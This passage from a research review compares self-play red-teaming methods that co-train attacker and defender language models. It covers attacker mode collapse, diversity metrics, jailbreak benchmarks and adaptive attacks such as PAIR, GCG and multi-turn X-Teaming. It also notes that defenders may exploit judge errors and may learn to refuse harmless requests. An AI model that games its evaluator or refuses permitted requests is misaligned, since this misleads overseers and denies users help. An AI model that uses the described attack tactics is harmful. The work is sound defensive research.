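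| AdvGame | Two separate models | Game that is not zero-sum; pairwise comparisons; averaged models write the training text |
| MAGIC | Two separate models | All weights trained; one player stays fixed while the other learns |
| TriPlay-RL | Attacker, defender and evaluator | Evaluator trained along with the players |
| AdvGRPO | Attacker and defender take turns of 10 steps | Separate reward channels; curriculum leading to multi-turn attacks |
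| CHASE | Attacker and defender take turns | Black-box updates |

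## Does the attacker keep finding new kinds of attack?

Self-play takes longer than training on a fixed attack set, and the extra time is worthwhile only if the attacker keeps changing. If the attacker settles on one kind of attack, the defender learns to refuse that kind but remains vulnerable to others, much as if it had trained on a fixed list. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. It appeared in early work that trained attackers against a target model that didn't change. In one run by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word. Researchers disagree about whether training the defender alongside the attacker prevents mode collapse.

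### How researchers measure variety

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each attack shares with the others. A high score means repetitive wording, but an attacker can lower it just by rephrasing the same idea.

Embedding similarity is less sensitive to wording. A sentence encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge. The average distance over all pairs of attacks measures how varied their meanings are. But meaning includes topic, so an attacker that uses one trick on many topics can still look varied.

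The third approach is to sort attacks by tactic, such as role play or fictional framing, and count the tactics. A plain count treats a tactic used once like one used a thousand times, so researchers often calculate an effective number instead. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic *i*, a common formula is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Ten equally common tactics give a result of 10. If one tactic accounts for 86.3% of attacks and six others share the rest equally, the result is only 1.9.

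### More variety than with a fixed defender

Liu and colleagues compared the Self-RedTeam attacker with one trained by the same method against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity. The difference in tactics was much larger. GPT-4o sorted the attacks using 35 tactics from *WildTeaming at Scale* and put 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacker's prompts under a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of prompts. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 with the fixed defender.

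The fixed-defender attacker also stopped following its seeds. Given 1,000 different seed prompts, it kept writing about a few subjects, such as disinformation campaigns. It also often changed the seed's class from harmless to harmful, as described earlier. The two faults are probably connected, since an attacker that ignores its seed can send almost the same successful prompt every time.

Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The original model's perplexity was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on the fixed-defender attacks. They interpret the gap as evidence of new strategies, but awkward or unusual wording would also raise perplexity, so the count of tactics is stronger evidence.

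Self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, even less diverse than those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Yet for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the defender trained without hidden reasoning resisted ready-made attacks about as well as the one trained with it. A more varied attacker therefore doesn't always produce a measurably safer defender, at least on those tests.

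### Narrowing while the defender learns

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the attacker in AdvGRPO, which alternates between attacker and defender every 10 steps, settled on a few framings, mostly fiction. They suspect this is why their defenders still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of DAN's persona prompts. They took the final defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. Stopping early limits this overfitting but doesn't widen the range of attacks.

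Two methods try to restore variety by controlling entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. One applies a bonus to the first five tokens when entropy falls too low, because the attacker usually commits to a framing there. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy. The table compares three attackers trained for 200 steps. A higher embedding distance means more variety.

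| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about 10 percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples, they found that the bonus mainly changed the setting of the fictional or professional pretext. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO changed little. Making word choice more random evidently does not make the attacker's strategies more varied. All three attackers faced a fixed defender, GPT-4.1, so the experiment does not show whether entropy control would work better in self-play.

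### Tracking the loss of variety

Chris Tava of Microsoft tracked the narrowing of attacks step by step in two studies. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. At each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained once on successful attacks using DPO. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

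To measure variety, Tava compared only attacks written for the same request, so that differences between requests could not hide repetition. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average embedding distance between attacks for request *b* after *u* updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 100% means that attacks for the same request are as varied as before training. In two of the runs, ADR first rose, to 141% after one update and 166% after two. By the end of training, it had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% in the three runs. But on 26 requests kept out of training, the first attack's success rate rose from at most 4% before training to 58–85% after it. Hypothetical or fictional framing grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

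The runs narrowed in different ways. Hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks at the end of one run but 32% at the end of another, where three other tactics made up 17–30% each. ADR was equally low in both runs. Attacks can therefore become more alike within each tactic while the mix of tactics stays fairly broad, and counting tactics would not reveal this.

ADR fell partly because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68–72% of the original variety remained. The decision to stop training also came after the measurements had dropped below 75%, the threshold for a clear loss, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the decline was large and appeared in all three runs.

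### Testing six possible causes

The first study had no run with a fixed defender, so it could not show whether training the attacker and defender together caused the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added a fixed-defender run, a new co-trained run, and a run at half the attacker's learning rate. The table gives the ADR and the share of attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

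| | Both trained | Defender fixed | Both trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 89.1% | 49.6% | 99.5% |
| ADR after 24 updates | 55.2% | 51.9% | 70.5% |
| Success after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

With a fixed defender, the attacker narrowed sooner, but the co-trained attacker had almost caught up by the end. In the last four updates of both runs, at least 80% of training attacks began with the same four words. Tava used these runs and the records of the three earlier ones to examine six explanations:

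| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The defender blocks some attacks and leaves fewer that work | Keep the defender fixed | The attacker narrowed anyway, and sooner |
| Some kinds of attack work better than others | Compare attacks that resemble earlier successes with attacks that resemble earlier failures | Those like earlier successes worked 10–15 points more often, even with a fixed defender |
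| The reward reinforces whatever works | Compare successful attacks with all attacks | Successful attacks were 7–30% less varied, from the first update onwards |
| The random choice of training examples distorts the mix | Compare the chosen examples with the full set | Almost no difference |
| A few very large updates trap the attacker | Halve the learning rate | ADR still fell by about 30 points with only small updates |
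| The measure reacts to longer attacks | Compare attacks of similar length | Length accounted for between a tenth and half of the fall |

Tava concludes that the narrowing probably starts with the reward. The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which AdvGRPO also uses. It normalises rewards much as Self-RedTeam does but compares each attack only with the others for the same request, and the reward includes no bonus for differing from other attacks. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Suppose all four successes use a fictional framing. The update then favours fictional framings and discourages everything else, including a promising new tactic that narrowly failed.

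This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it directly by changing the reward or by measuring whether updates made particular attacks more likely. If it were the full explanation, tactics overrepresented among successful attacks should become more common at the next update. In the three earlier runs, the correlation between a tactic's overrepresentation among successes and its change in frequency at the next update was close to zero (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01).

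The defender's effect on this narrowing is also uncertain. Tava estimates that defender updates delayed it by about six attacker updates, because ADR first fell below 75% at update 10 with the fixed defender and at update 16 with the co-trained one. But the three co-trained runs in the first study fell below 75% at updates 12, 10 and 11. The new co-trained run was unusually slow, so the typical delay may be only an update or so. There is better evidence that a learning defender slows the decline after that point. At update 12, ADR was 70–89% in the four co-trained runs and 49.6% in the fixed-defender run. However, there was only one fixed-defender run, and chance differences early in training were large.

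These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose self-play attacker in Self-RedTeam stayed varied throughout training. A likely reason is that Tava's defender was weaker. In Tava's co-trained run, each defender update took only about 12 small steps, and 57–65% of training attacks still worked near the end, about the same as against the fixed defender. When most attacks succeed, training puts little pressure on the attacker to change them. Self-RedTeam's defender learned to resist nearly all attacks, so old tactics stopped working. The rewards also differ, since Self-RedTeam's attacker must stay faithful to its seed prompts, some of which are harmless. No published experiment varies only the defender's strength.

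### Facing several defenders

An attacker trained against a single defender may keep exploiting one weakness, even if the defender also learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with OpenAI's attacker of the same name, which was trained mainly for prompt injection. In preliminary self-play runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, reduced the collapse. No single attack worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its particular weakness.

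In one test, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had tailored at least some of them to their targets. Differences between defenders can therefore push an attacker towards variety even when the defenders are not learning. However, the test does not measure how many tactics the attacker used, and the researchers publish no diversity scores comparing training against one defender with training against many.

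New strategies also emerged over time in a controlled self-play experiment. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a strategy and dipped as the defender learned to resist it. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more complex attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning appeared only later. An attacker trained alone was more prone to mode collapse and did worse against defenders it had not trained with, which agrees with the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

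### Whether later attackers forget

An attacker that keeps changing could also learn to beat the current defender but lose the ability to beat older ones, as in the cycle between two disguises described earlier. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by saving the attacker and defender at several points in training and testing the saved versions against each other. On a task in which the attacker tries to override higher-priority instructions, later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. If the two sides had simply been cycling, later attackers should have done worse against some of the older defenders.

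In the SEAS pairings shown earlier, each new attacker also did better than the last against the original defender, and each new defender did better than the last against the original attacker.

An attacker that beats old defenders may still have lost the ability to use its old tactics, because a single strong new attack could beat them all. To detect that kind of forgetting, researchers would have to sort the attacks from each version of the attacker by tactic as well as count its wins.

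## Do co-evolving attackers make refusals more robust than fixed attack sets?

In most published comparisons, a defender trained by self-play resists disguised requests better than one trained on fixed prompts. The advantage is clearest on tests that resemble the training data and less certain on others. Few experiments vary only whether the attacker learns, so it is hard to tell how much that learning contributes to the advantage.

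A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same seed prompts, with the same judge and about the same amount of computation, but only one copy would face an attacker that learns. Researchers would then test both copies against attack methods that were not used to train either one. They would repeat the whole experiment because results can differ between runs of the same method.

The comparison also depends on what the defender trained without self-play faces. It could face a fixed attack set, whose wording never changes, or a frozen attacker, a model that keeps writing new prompts but never learns from the results. Self-play might beat training on a fixed set simply because the defender sees new attacks. If it also beats training against a frozen attacker, the attacker's learning must be contributing something.

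### Self-RedTeam against fixed prompts

Among comparisons with fixed prompts, the one by Liu and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 against a co-evolving attacker and on fixed prompts, using the same source of seeds and the same judge. They also ran each method with and without the supervised data that preserves conversational quality. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on disguised harmful prompts.

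| Training of Qwen2.5 14B | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Fixed prompts, with supervised data | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play, with supervised data | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

When both methods included supervised data, self-play led to a lower attack success rate than training on fixed prompts, by 34% on WildGuardTest, 26% on WildJailbreak and 24% on HarmBench. The two methods had equal rates on DAN.

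Without supervised data, self-play did better than training on fixed prompts on all four tests, and its ASR on DAN was a third as high. Adding supervised data removed much of this lead. On WildJailbreak, it raised the ASR for self-play by 10 points and left the rate for fixed prompts almost unchanged. But a developer could hardly leave these data out, because without them both models won fewer than 23% of their AlpacaEval comparisons, against 36.9% for the original model.

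Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models. Each cell below shows the ASR after training on fixed prompts, then the ASR after self-play, both with supervised data.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.0%, 24.5% | 65.5%, 53.9% | 19.3%, 17.8% | 32.8%, 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.2%, 17.9% | 56.6%, 48.9% | 15.9%, 16.1% | 21.4%, 22.2% |
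| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2%, 9.4% | 25.9%, 21.4% | 13.7%, 14.4% | 23.0%, 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 25.1%, 13.8% | 43.2%, 24.0% | 26.0%, 22.1% | 45.2%, 39.6% |

Across all five models, self-play had the lower attack success rate in all ten comparisons on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, but in only four of the ten on HarmBench and DAN. Without supervised data, it had the lower rate in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

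Many of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Another table in the same paper lists the ASR of the self-play version of Llama 3.1 on DAN as 21.3% rather than 23.9%, which would put it ahead of fixed prompts. For the Llama model with its refusals removed, eight self-play checkpoints averaged 24.0% on WildJailbreak, with a spread of 8.1 points either way. The 43.2% for fixed prompts is well outside that range, but the gap for the ordinary Llama model is only 4.5 points.

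The attacker's refusals may have limited self-play on the ordinary Llama model, because they teach the defender little about disguised requests. In a sample of this attacker's rewrites, 25.3% were refusals to write an attack, compared with 7.2% for the Llama version with refusals removed and at most 0.11% for the Qwen models.

#### What the fixed prompts were

A more serious weakness is that the baseline defender apparently trained on undisguised requests only. Liu and colleagues describe the baseline as training against static attack datasets, but the training prompts listed in their appendix are all plain requests, some harmful and some harmless. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of these prompts, while the baseline apparently used them all unchanged.

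If so, only the self-play defender was trained on disguised requests. The comparison then shows that this training helps, but not that the attacks have to keep changing. A fixed set of disguised prompts, which is the obvious baseline to add, might have produced much of the same improvement. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding disguised prompts to a fixed training set greatly reduced compliance with disguised requests, though the test prompts came from the same procedure as the training ones.

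In training, the baseline defender soon gave almost no harmful answers and judged when to refuse better than the self-play defender did, but it then did worse on the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to static attacks. Plain prompts would also explain it, since a defender can learn to handle them without learning to recognize disguised harmful requests.

### Where the headline figures come from

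The abstract reports that Self-RedTeam improves safety by "up to 95%". This figure compares the trained model with the original, not with a model trained on fixed prompts. It apparently refers to Llama 3.1, whose attack success rate on the undisguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest fell six percentage points, from 6.3% to 0.3%. The defender trained on fixed prompts with supervised data also reached 0.3%.

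Self-play improved on the original models by an average of 33.4%, 39.5% and 44.7% for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and 45.2% for Llama 3.1. Each figure averages the relative changes in nine measures of refusing harmful requests. The same average for training on fixed prompts with supervised data is 36.6% for the largest Qwen model and 45.6% for Llama. By this measure, self-play added about eight percentage points on the largest Qwen model and nothing on Llama.

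Liu and colleagues also say that self-play improved the 14-billion-parameter model's safety by a further 17.33% compared with fixed prompts. Averaging the relative changes in all eleven safety and compliance columns gives almost the same number. More than half of that average comes from one column, the plain requests in WildGuardTest, where the ASR fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. The changes on disguised prompts in the first table are a better guide to the size of the effect.

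### Attackers that write but do not learn

Two studies using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 included a frozen attacker. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce output in the right format before freezing it. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, such as role play and translation, and then froze it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in each case.

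| System and test | Original model | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| AdvGame, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame, DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| MAGIC, StrongREJECT | 3.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

In AdvGame, training against a frozen attacker produced 99% of the improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Letting the attacker learn halved the remaining attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak, a substantial gain on a test of 2,000 prompts. The gap on DAN is less certain because that test has only about 300 prompts. Paulus and colleagues conclude that a learning attacker makes the training more varied and challenging. But other choices mattered more. For example, removing the averaged models raised the ASR on WildJailbreak far more than freezing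 the attacker did.

In MAGIC, by contrast, the defender trained against a frozen attacker gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained against a learning attacker. It also refused more harmless requests, so it may just have been more cautious. A third defender, trained against a model with no special training in attacks, had the lowest ASR on WildJailbreak, 8.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests than the defender trained against a learning attacker. Training against a learning attacker in MAGIC therefore led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but did not lower the ASR.

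The two studies' results may differ because of their starting attackers. MAGIC's attacker was already skilled and varied when training began, so it had less to gain from further learning, whereas AdvGame's had learned only the format. The studies also differ in their rewards, judges and training algorithms, and neither repeats the comparison with a second model in its main results.

#### The same attacks in a different order

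The SEAS experiments by Diao and colleagues include a different kind of control, a defender trained on the pooled data all at once. The defender trained round by round ended up much safer, so the order must have mattered. One possible reason is that the pooled data contained answers from later defenders, which the original model would rarely have written. Preference training, which compares pairs of answers, may teach a model less when neither answer resembles what it currently produces. If so, the benefit comes as much from up-to-date answers as from up-to-date attacks.

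MART's defender also improved least when the attacker's weights stayed fixed. OpenAI compared GPT-Red attackers trained alone with those trained in self-play, but it measured the attackers' strength at prompt injection, so the results provide little evidence about refusals.

#### Comparisons with other defences

Wang and colleagues say that Safety Self-Play significantly outperforms baselines trained on static adversarial data. However, they did not train a defender on fixed attacks based on the same 5,000 harmful goals, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from self-play rather than other differences between the methods. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Safety Self-Play had an average attack success rate of 2.0% across six kinds of attack. The next lowest was 3.5%, for ACE-Safety, in which attack and defence also evolve together.

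The details of a method evidently matter at least as much as whether its attacker learns. Two co-evolving methods top the ranking, but MART, which also trains its attacker, averaged 12.9%, while CircuitBreakers, which changes a model's internal activations and uses no learning attacker, averaged 8.0%.

### Adaptive attacks

Most of the tests so far use ready-made prompts. Three teams have also run adaptive attacks against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, making it the most widely tested defender in this literature. They used PAIR, the numerical search GCG, the multi-turn X-Teaming, TAP and AutoDAN. TAP refines prompts as PAIR does but explores several lines of attack at once, while AutoDAN evolves readable prompts through selection and mutation. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later system, discovers its own strategies.

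| Attack | Study | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Study's own defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Self-RedTeam | 30.5% | 18.5% | – |
| PAIR | AdvGame | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| PAIR | MAGIC | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | AdvGame | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| TAP | MAGIC | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | Self-RedTeam | 55.5% | 33.6% | – |
| AutoDAN | MAGIC | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | MAGIC | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
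| GCG | AdvGame | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| GCG | MAGIC | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | Self-RedTeam | 88.0% | 80.0% | – |
| X-Teaming | MAGIC | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Self-play reduced the attack success rate in every row of the table, but the size of the reduction depends on who ran the test. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% in the Self-RedTeam study, 28% in the MAGIC study and 17% in the AdvGame study. Some disagreement is expected, because the two later teams used the released version of the model and their own settings.

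AdvGame's defender was by far the strongest against PAIR and TAP, which attack in ordinary language, but it did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG's strings. Paulus and colleagues designed their defence for natural-language attacks, so they would expect this pattern.

Attacks over several turns remain a largely unsolved problem. In the Self-RedTeam study, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 80%, or from 44 to 40 of 50 harmful behaviours, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate fell more for the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 62%, and by a similar amount for the largest, from 76% to 66%.

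The scoring makes X-Teaming hard to resist. It tries ten plans for each behaviour, and one success is enough. If each plan works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-q)^{10}$$

Halving *q* from 20% to 10% lowers this chance only from 89% to 65%, so a defender could improve a great deal on single attempts and still have a high ASR. But Self-RedTeam barely improved on single attempts either. Wen and colleagues found that of 1,580 attempts, 50.7% succeeded against the original model and 50.4% against Self-RedTeam. MAGIC's defender did somewhat better, at 43.0%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may be why it helps so little against attacks that spread a request over a conversation.

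None of these tests includes a defender trained on fixed prompts or against a frozen attacker, so they show that self-play helps against adaptive attacks, but not that it helps more than simpler training would. The tests also use standard attacks with default or modest settings, and a determined attacker could use stronger ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences they tested, including many with very low reported attack success rates.

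### Does the judge exaggerate the gains?

When the training judge also scores the final test, a defender may look safer only because it has learned to exploit that judge's errors. Liu and colleagues offer three replies to this concern.

First, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Eight of the eleven safety and compliance measures improved. The ASR on WildJailbreak, for instance, was 44.1% when Qwen3Guard was the training judge and 48.9% when WildGuard was, averaged over three runs. If the earlier gains had come from exploiting errors peculiar to WildGuard, changing the training judge should have made the results worse. This is good evidence that they didn't, though they could still have come from errors that the two judges share.

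The second reply is that separate judges scored the adaptive attacks. A HarmBench classifier scored PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. The gains are clear under the HarmBench classifier but small under GPT-4o, as the X-Teaming results in the table above show.

The third reply is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench have predefined labels and do not depend on a guard model. But those labels classify the prompts, and the answers still need to be classified. According to their appendix, the evaluation uses a classifier to decide whether each answer is harmful or a refusal.

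#### The same model under three judges

Tests by other teams are more informative. Paulus and colleagues scored the released 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o, and Wen and colleagues scored it with Qwen3Guard. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the original model and then for Self-RedTeam.

| Disguised prompts from | Self-RedTeam study | AdvGame study (GPT-4o) | MAGIC study (Qwen3Guard) |
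|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3%, 17.9% | 38.6%, 22.0% | 36.5%, 25.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4%, 48.9% | 69.6%, 41.1% | 70.1%, 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 27.8%, 16.1% | 31.6%, 16.8% | 36.3%, 23.7% |
| DAN | 39.0%, 22.2% | 36.3%, 36.3% | 32.7%, 32.3% |

On the first three tests, the ASR fell by 30–47% under every judge, so most of Self-RedTeam's improvement is real. On DAN, the improvement disappeared under both new judges. The released model may differ from the one in the paper, or the original scoring may have been too lenient there. However, when Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with the Self-RedTeam code, its ASR on DAN fell from 49.3% to 32.3%, again with GPT-4o as judge, so self-play can improve results on this test.

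#### A larger disagreement over MAGIC

MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard both for its rewards and for its main tests, so the objection applies to it more directly. Wen and colleagues also scored the 320 plain requests in HarmBench with GPT-4o, which allows a check:

| Defender | ASR, Qwen3Guard | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

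The judges' scores are similar for the original model but differ for the trained ones. Qwen3Guard's scores imply 6 harmful answers from MAGIC's defender, while GPT-4o's imply 43. MAGIC therefore removed 92% of the harmful answers according to Qwen3Guard's scores, but less than half according to GPT-4o's.

Self-RedTeam has a similar gap even though its usual judge was WildGuard, not Qwen3Guard, so the gap here may not simply reflect a defender that learned to satisfy its own judge. The two guard models may make similar mistakes, so that a defender trained with one can also mislead the other. Or GPT-4o may have judged the trained defenders' answers too harshly. The two columns also come from different testing programs, which could explain part of the gap. Both judges rank the three models in the same order, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

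AdvGame's results are less exposed to this problem because open models judged the answers in training and GPT-4o judged them in testing. One experiment shows why this separation is useful. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing them, both players' rewards looked better during training, but the finished defender was less safe. They suspect the players had found ways to exploit the individual scores.

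### Familiar test data and small models

Another objection is that the tests are too close to the training data. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all take seed prompts from WildJailbreak and report results on its test portion. The test prompts are different, but they come from the same project and cover similar topics. This is less of a problem when comparing two training methods, because both defenders train on the same source. The overlap could still favour self-play if the attacker's rewrites resemble the disguised prompts in the test.

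The results give the objection some support. When training included supervised data, Self-RedTeam beat fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for all five models but on DAN for only one. AdvGame's learning attacker also made its largest difference on WildJailbreak. However, self-play without supervised data usually did better on DAN and HarmBench too, so familiar data cannot be the whole explanation. As a precaution, Wang and colleagues removed from the Safety Self-Play test set any harmful goal that appeared in training.

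The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Every direct comparison of self-play with fixed prompts or frozen attackers in these online systems used a Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 model, both from 2024, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models with more safety training start with fewer failures, so they could learn less from a fixed attack set and benefit more from an attacker that keeps learning. Successful attacks could also become so rare that the attacker has little to learn from.

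The advantage of self-play over fixed prompts does not shrink as Qwen models grow from 3B to 14B parameters. With supervised data, self-play's ASR on WildJailbreak was lower than that of fixed prompts by 18% for the 3B model, 14% for the 7B model and 26% for the 14B model. These three sizes are too few and too close together to predict the result for a model many times larger.

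## Does self-play make models refuse harmless requests?

As shown earlier, a defender can lower its attack success rate (ASR) just by refusing more often. In most tests of Qwen models, self-play changes the share of harmless requests that the model refuses by only a few percentage points. On Llama models, this share sometimes rises much more, and the size of the increase depends heavily on the details of training.

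### Why refusing everything can pay

Suppose a share *h* of the defender's prompts is harmful. With Self-RedTeam's two outcome rewards set to one point each, a defender that refuses everything earns 2*h* on average, and one that tells harmful and harmless prompts apart perfectly earns 2. The benefit of learning the difference is

$$2-2h = 2(1-h)$$

When harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, a policy that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one outscores blanket refusal by an average of 1 point per prompt. The gap shrinks to 0.1 points when 95% of prompts are harmful. If the attacker sends only harmful prompts, no policy scores higher than blanket refusal.

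Even when training includes harmless prompts, some pressure to refuse them remains. A good attacker makes harmful prompts look innocent and innocent ones look suspicious, so the defender sees more prompts that it cannot classify. With these rewards, refusing such a prompt has a higher expected reward than answering it once the chance that it is harmful exceeds one third. If 100 prompts look the same to the defender and 40 of them are harmful, it learns to refuse all 100, including the 60 harmless ones. If this happens in practice, needless refusals should appear mainly on prompts that resemble attacks, not on ordinary questions.

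The main ways to counter refusals of harmless requests are to include harmless seed prompts, reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, score helpfulness separately (as AdvGame does), and train on supervised examples of ordinary conversation. Self-RedTeam uses all of these except the separate score. Liu and colleagues also filtered harmful answers and wrong refusals out of their supervised examples.

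Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for provoking needless refusals, but its written instructions for harmless seeds conflict with that reward. They tell the attacker to draw out a harmful answer, and they define any harmless response as a loss, which would include a refusal. The attacker can therefore learn only from the reward that provoking a refusal is worthwhile. Safety Self-Play uses no harmless seeds.

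### Self-RedTeam on harmless requests

Liu and colleagues measured benign compliance, the share of harmless requests a model answers, on XSTest's short questions with alarming words and on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The table gives the results for each set. Both trained versions used supervised data.

| Model | Lookalikes: original | Fixed prompts | Self-play | XSTest: original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
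|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.2% | 89.4% | 80.6% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% |

On XSTest, the four models with ordinary safety training refused slightly fewer harmless requests after self-play. They also refused fewer after training on fixed prompts, so the improvement probably comes from the harmless seeds and the refusal reward, which both methods share, rather than from the attacker.

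Self-play lowered every model's compliance on the lookalikes, as the argument about doubtful prompts predicts, and always by more than training on fixed prompts did. The drop was only one to three percentage points for the Qwen models. It was much larger for the Llama model with its refusals removed, which had to learn refusal almost from nothing. The exact size of that drop is uncertain, because compliance varied by about seven points either way across eight checkpoints of the model.

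The defenders also became better at telling disguised harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. One measure of this is the percentage of harmless lookalikes a model answers minus its ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. A model that answers every prompt or refuses every prompt scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 25 originally, 48 after training on fixed prompts and 60 after self-play. The other four models also scored higher after self-play than after training on fixed prompts, by 4 to 10 points.

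Compared with training on fixed prompts, self-play made the 14-billion-parameter model refuse about two more of every 100 harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, and prevented about 13 harmful answers per 100 disguised attacks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If the harmless prompts were seven times as common as the attacks, self-play would cause about one needless refusal for each harmful answer it prevented. Real users seldom send either kind.

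A learning attacker does not always make a defender more cautious. In MAGIC, the defender refused fewer harmless requests when it trained against a learning attacker than when it trained against a frozen one.

### Hidden reasoning and the Llama models

When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from self-play, both Llama models refused far more of the harmless lookalikes. The table compares the ordinary Llama 3.1 with three trained versions of it.

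| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, disguised harmful prompts | Lookalikes answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
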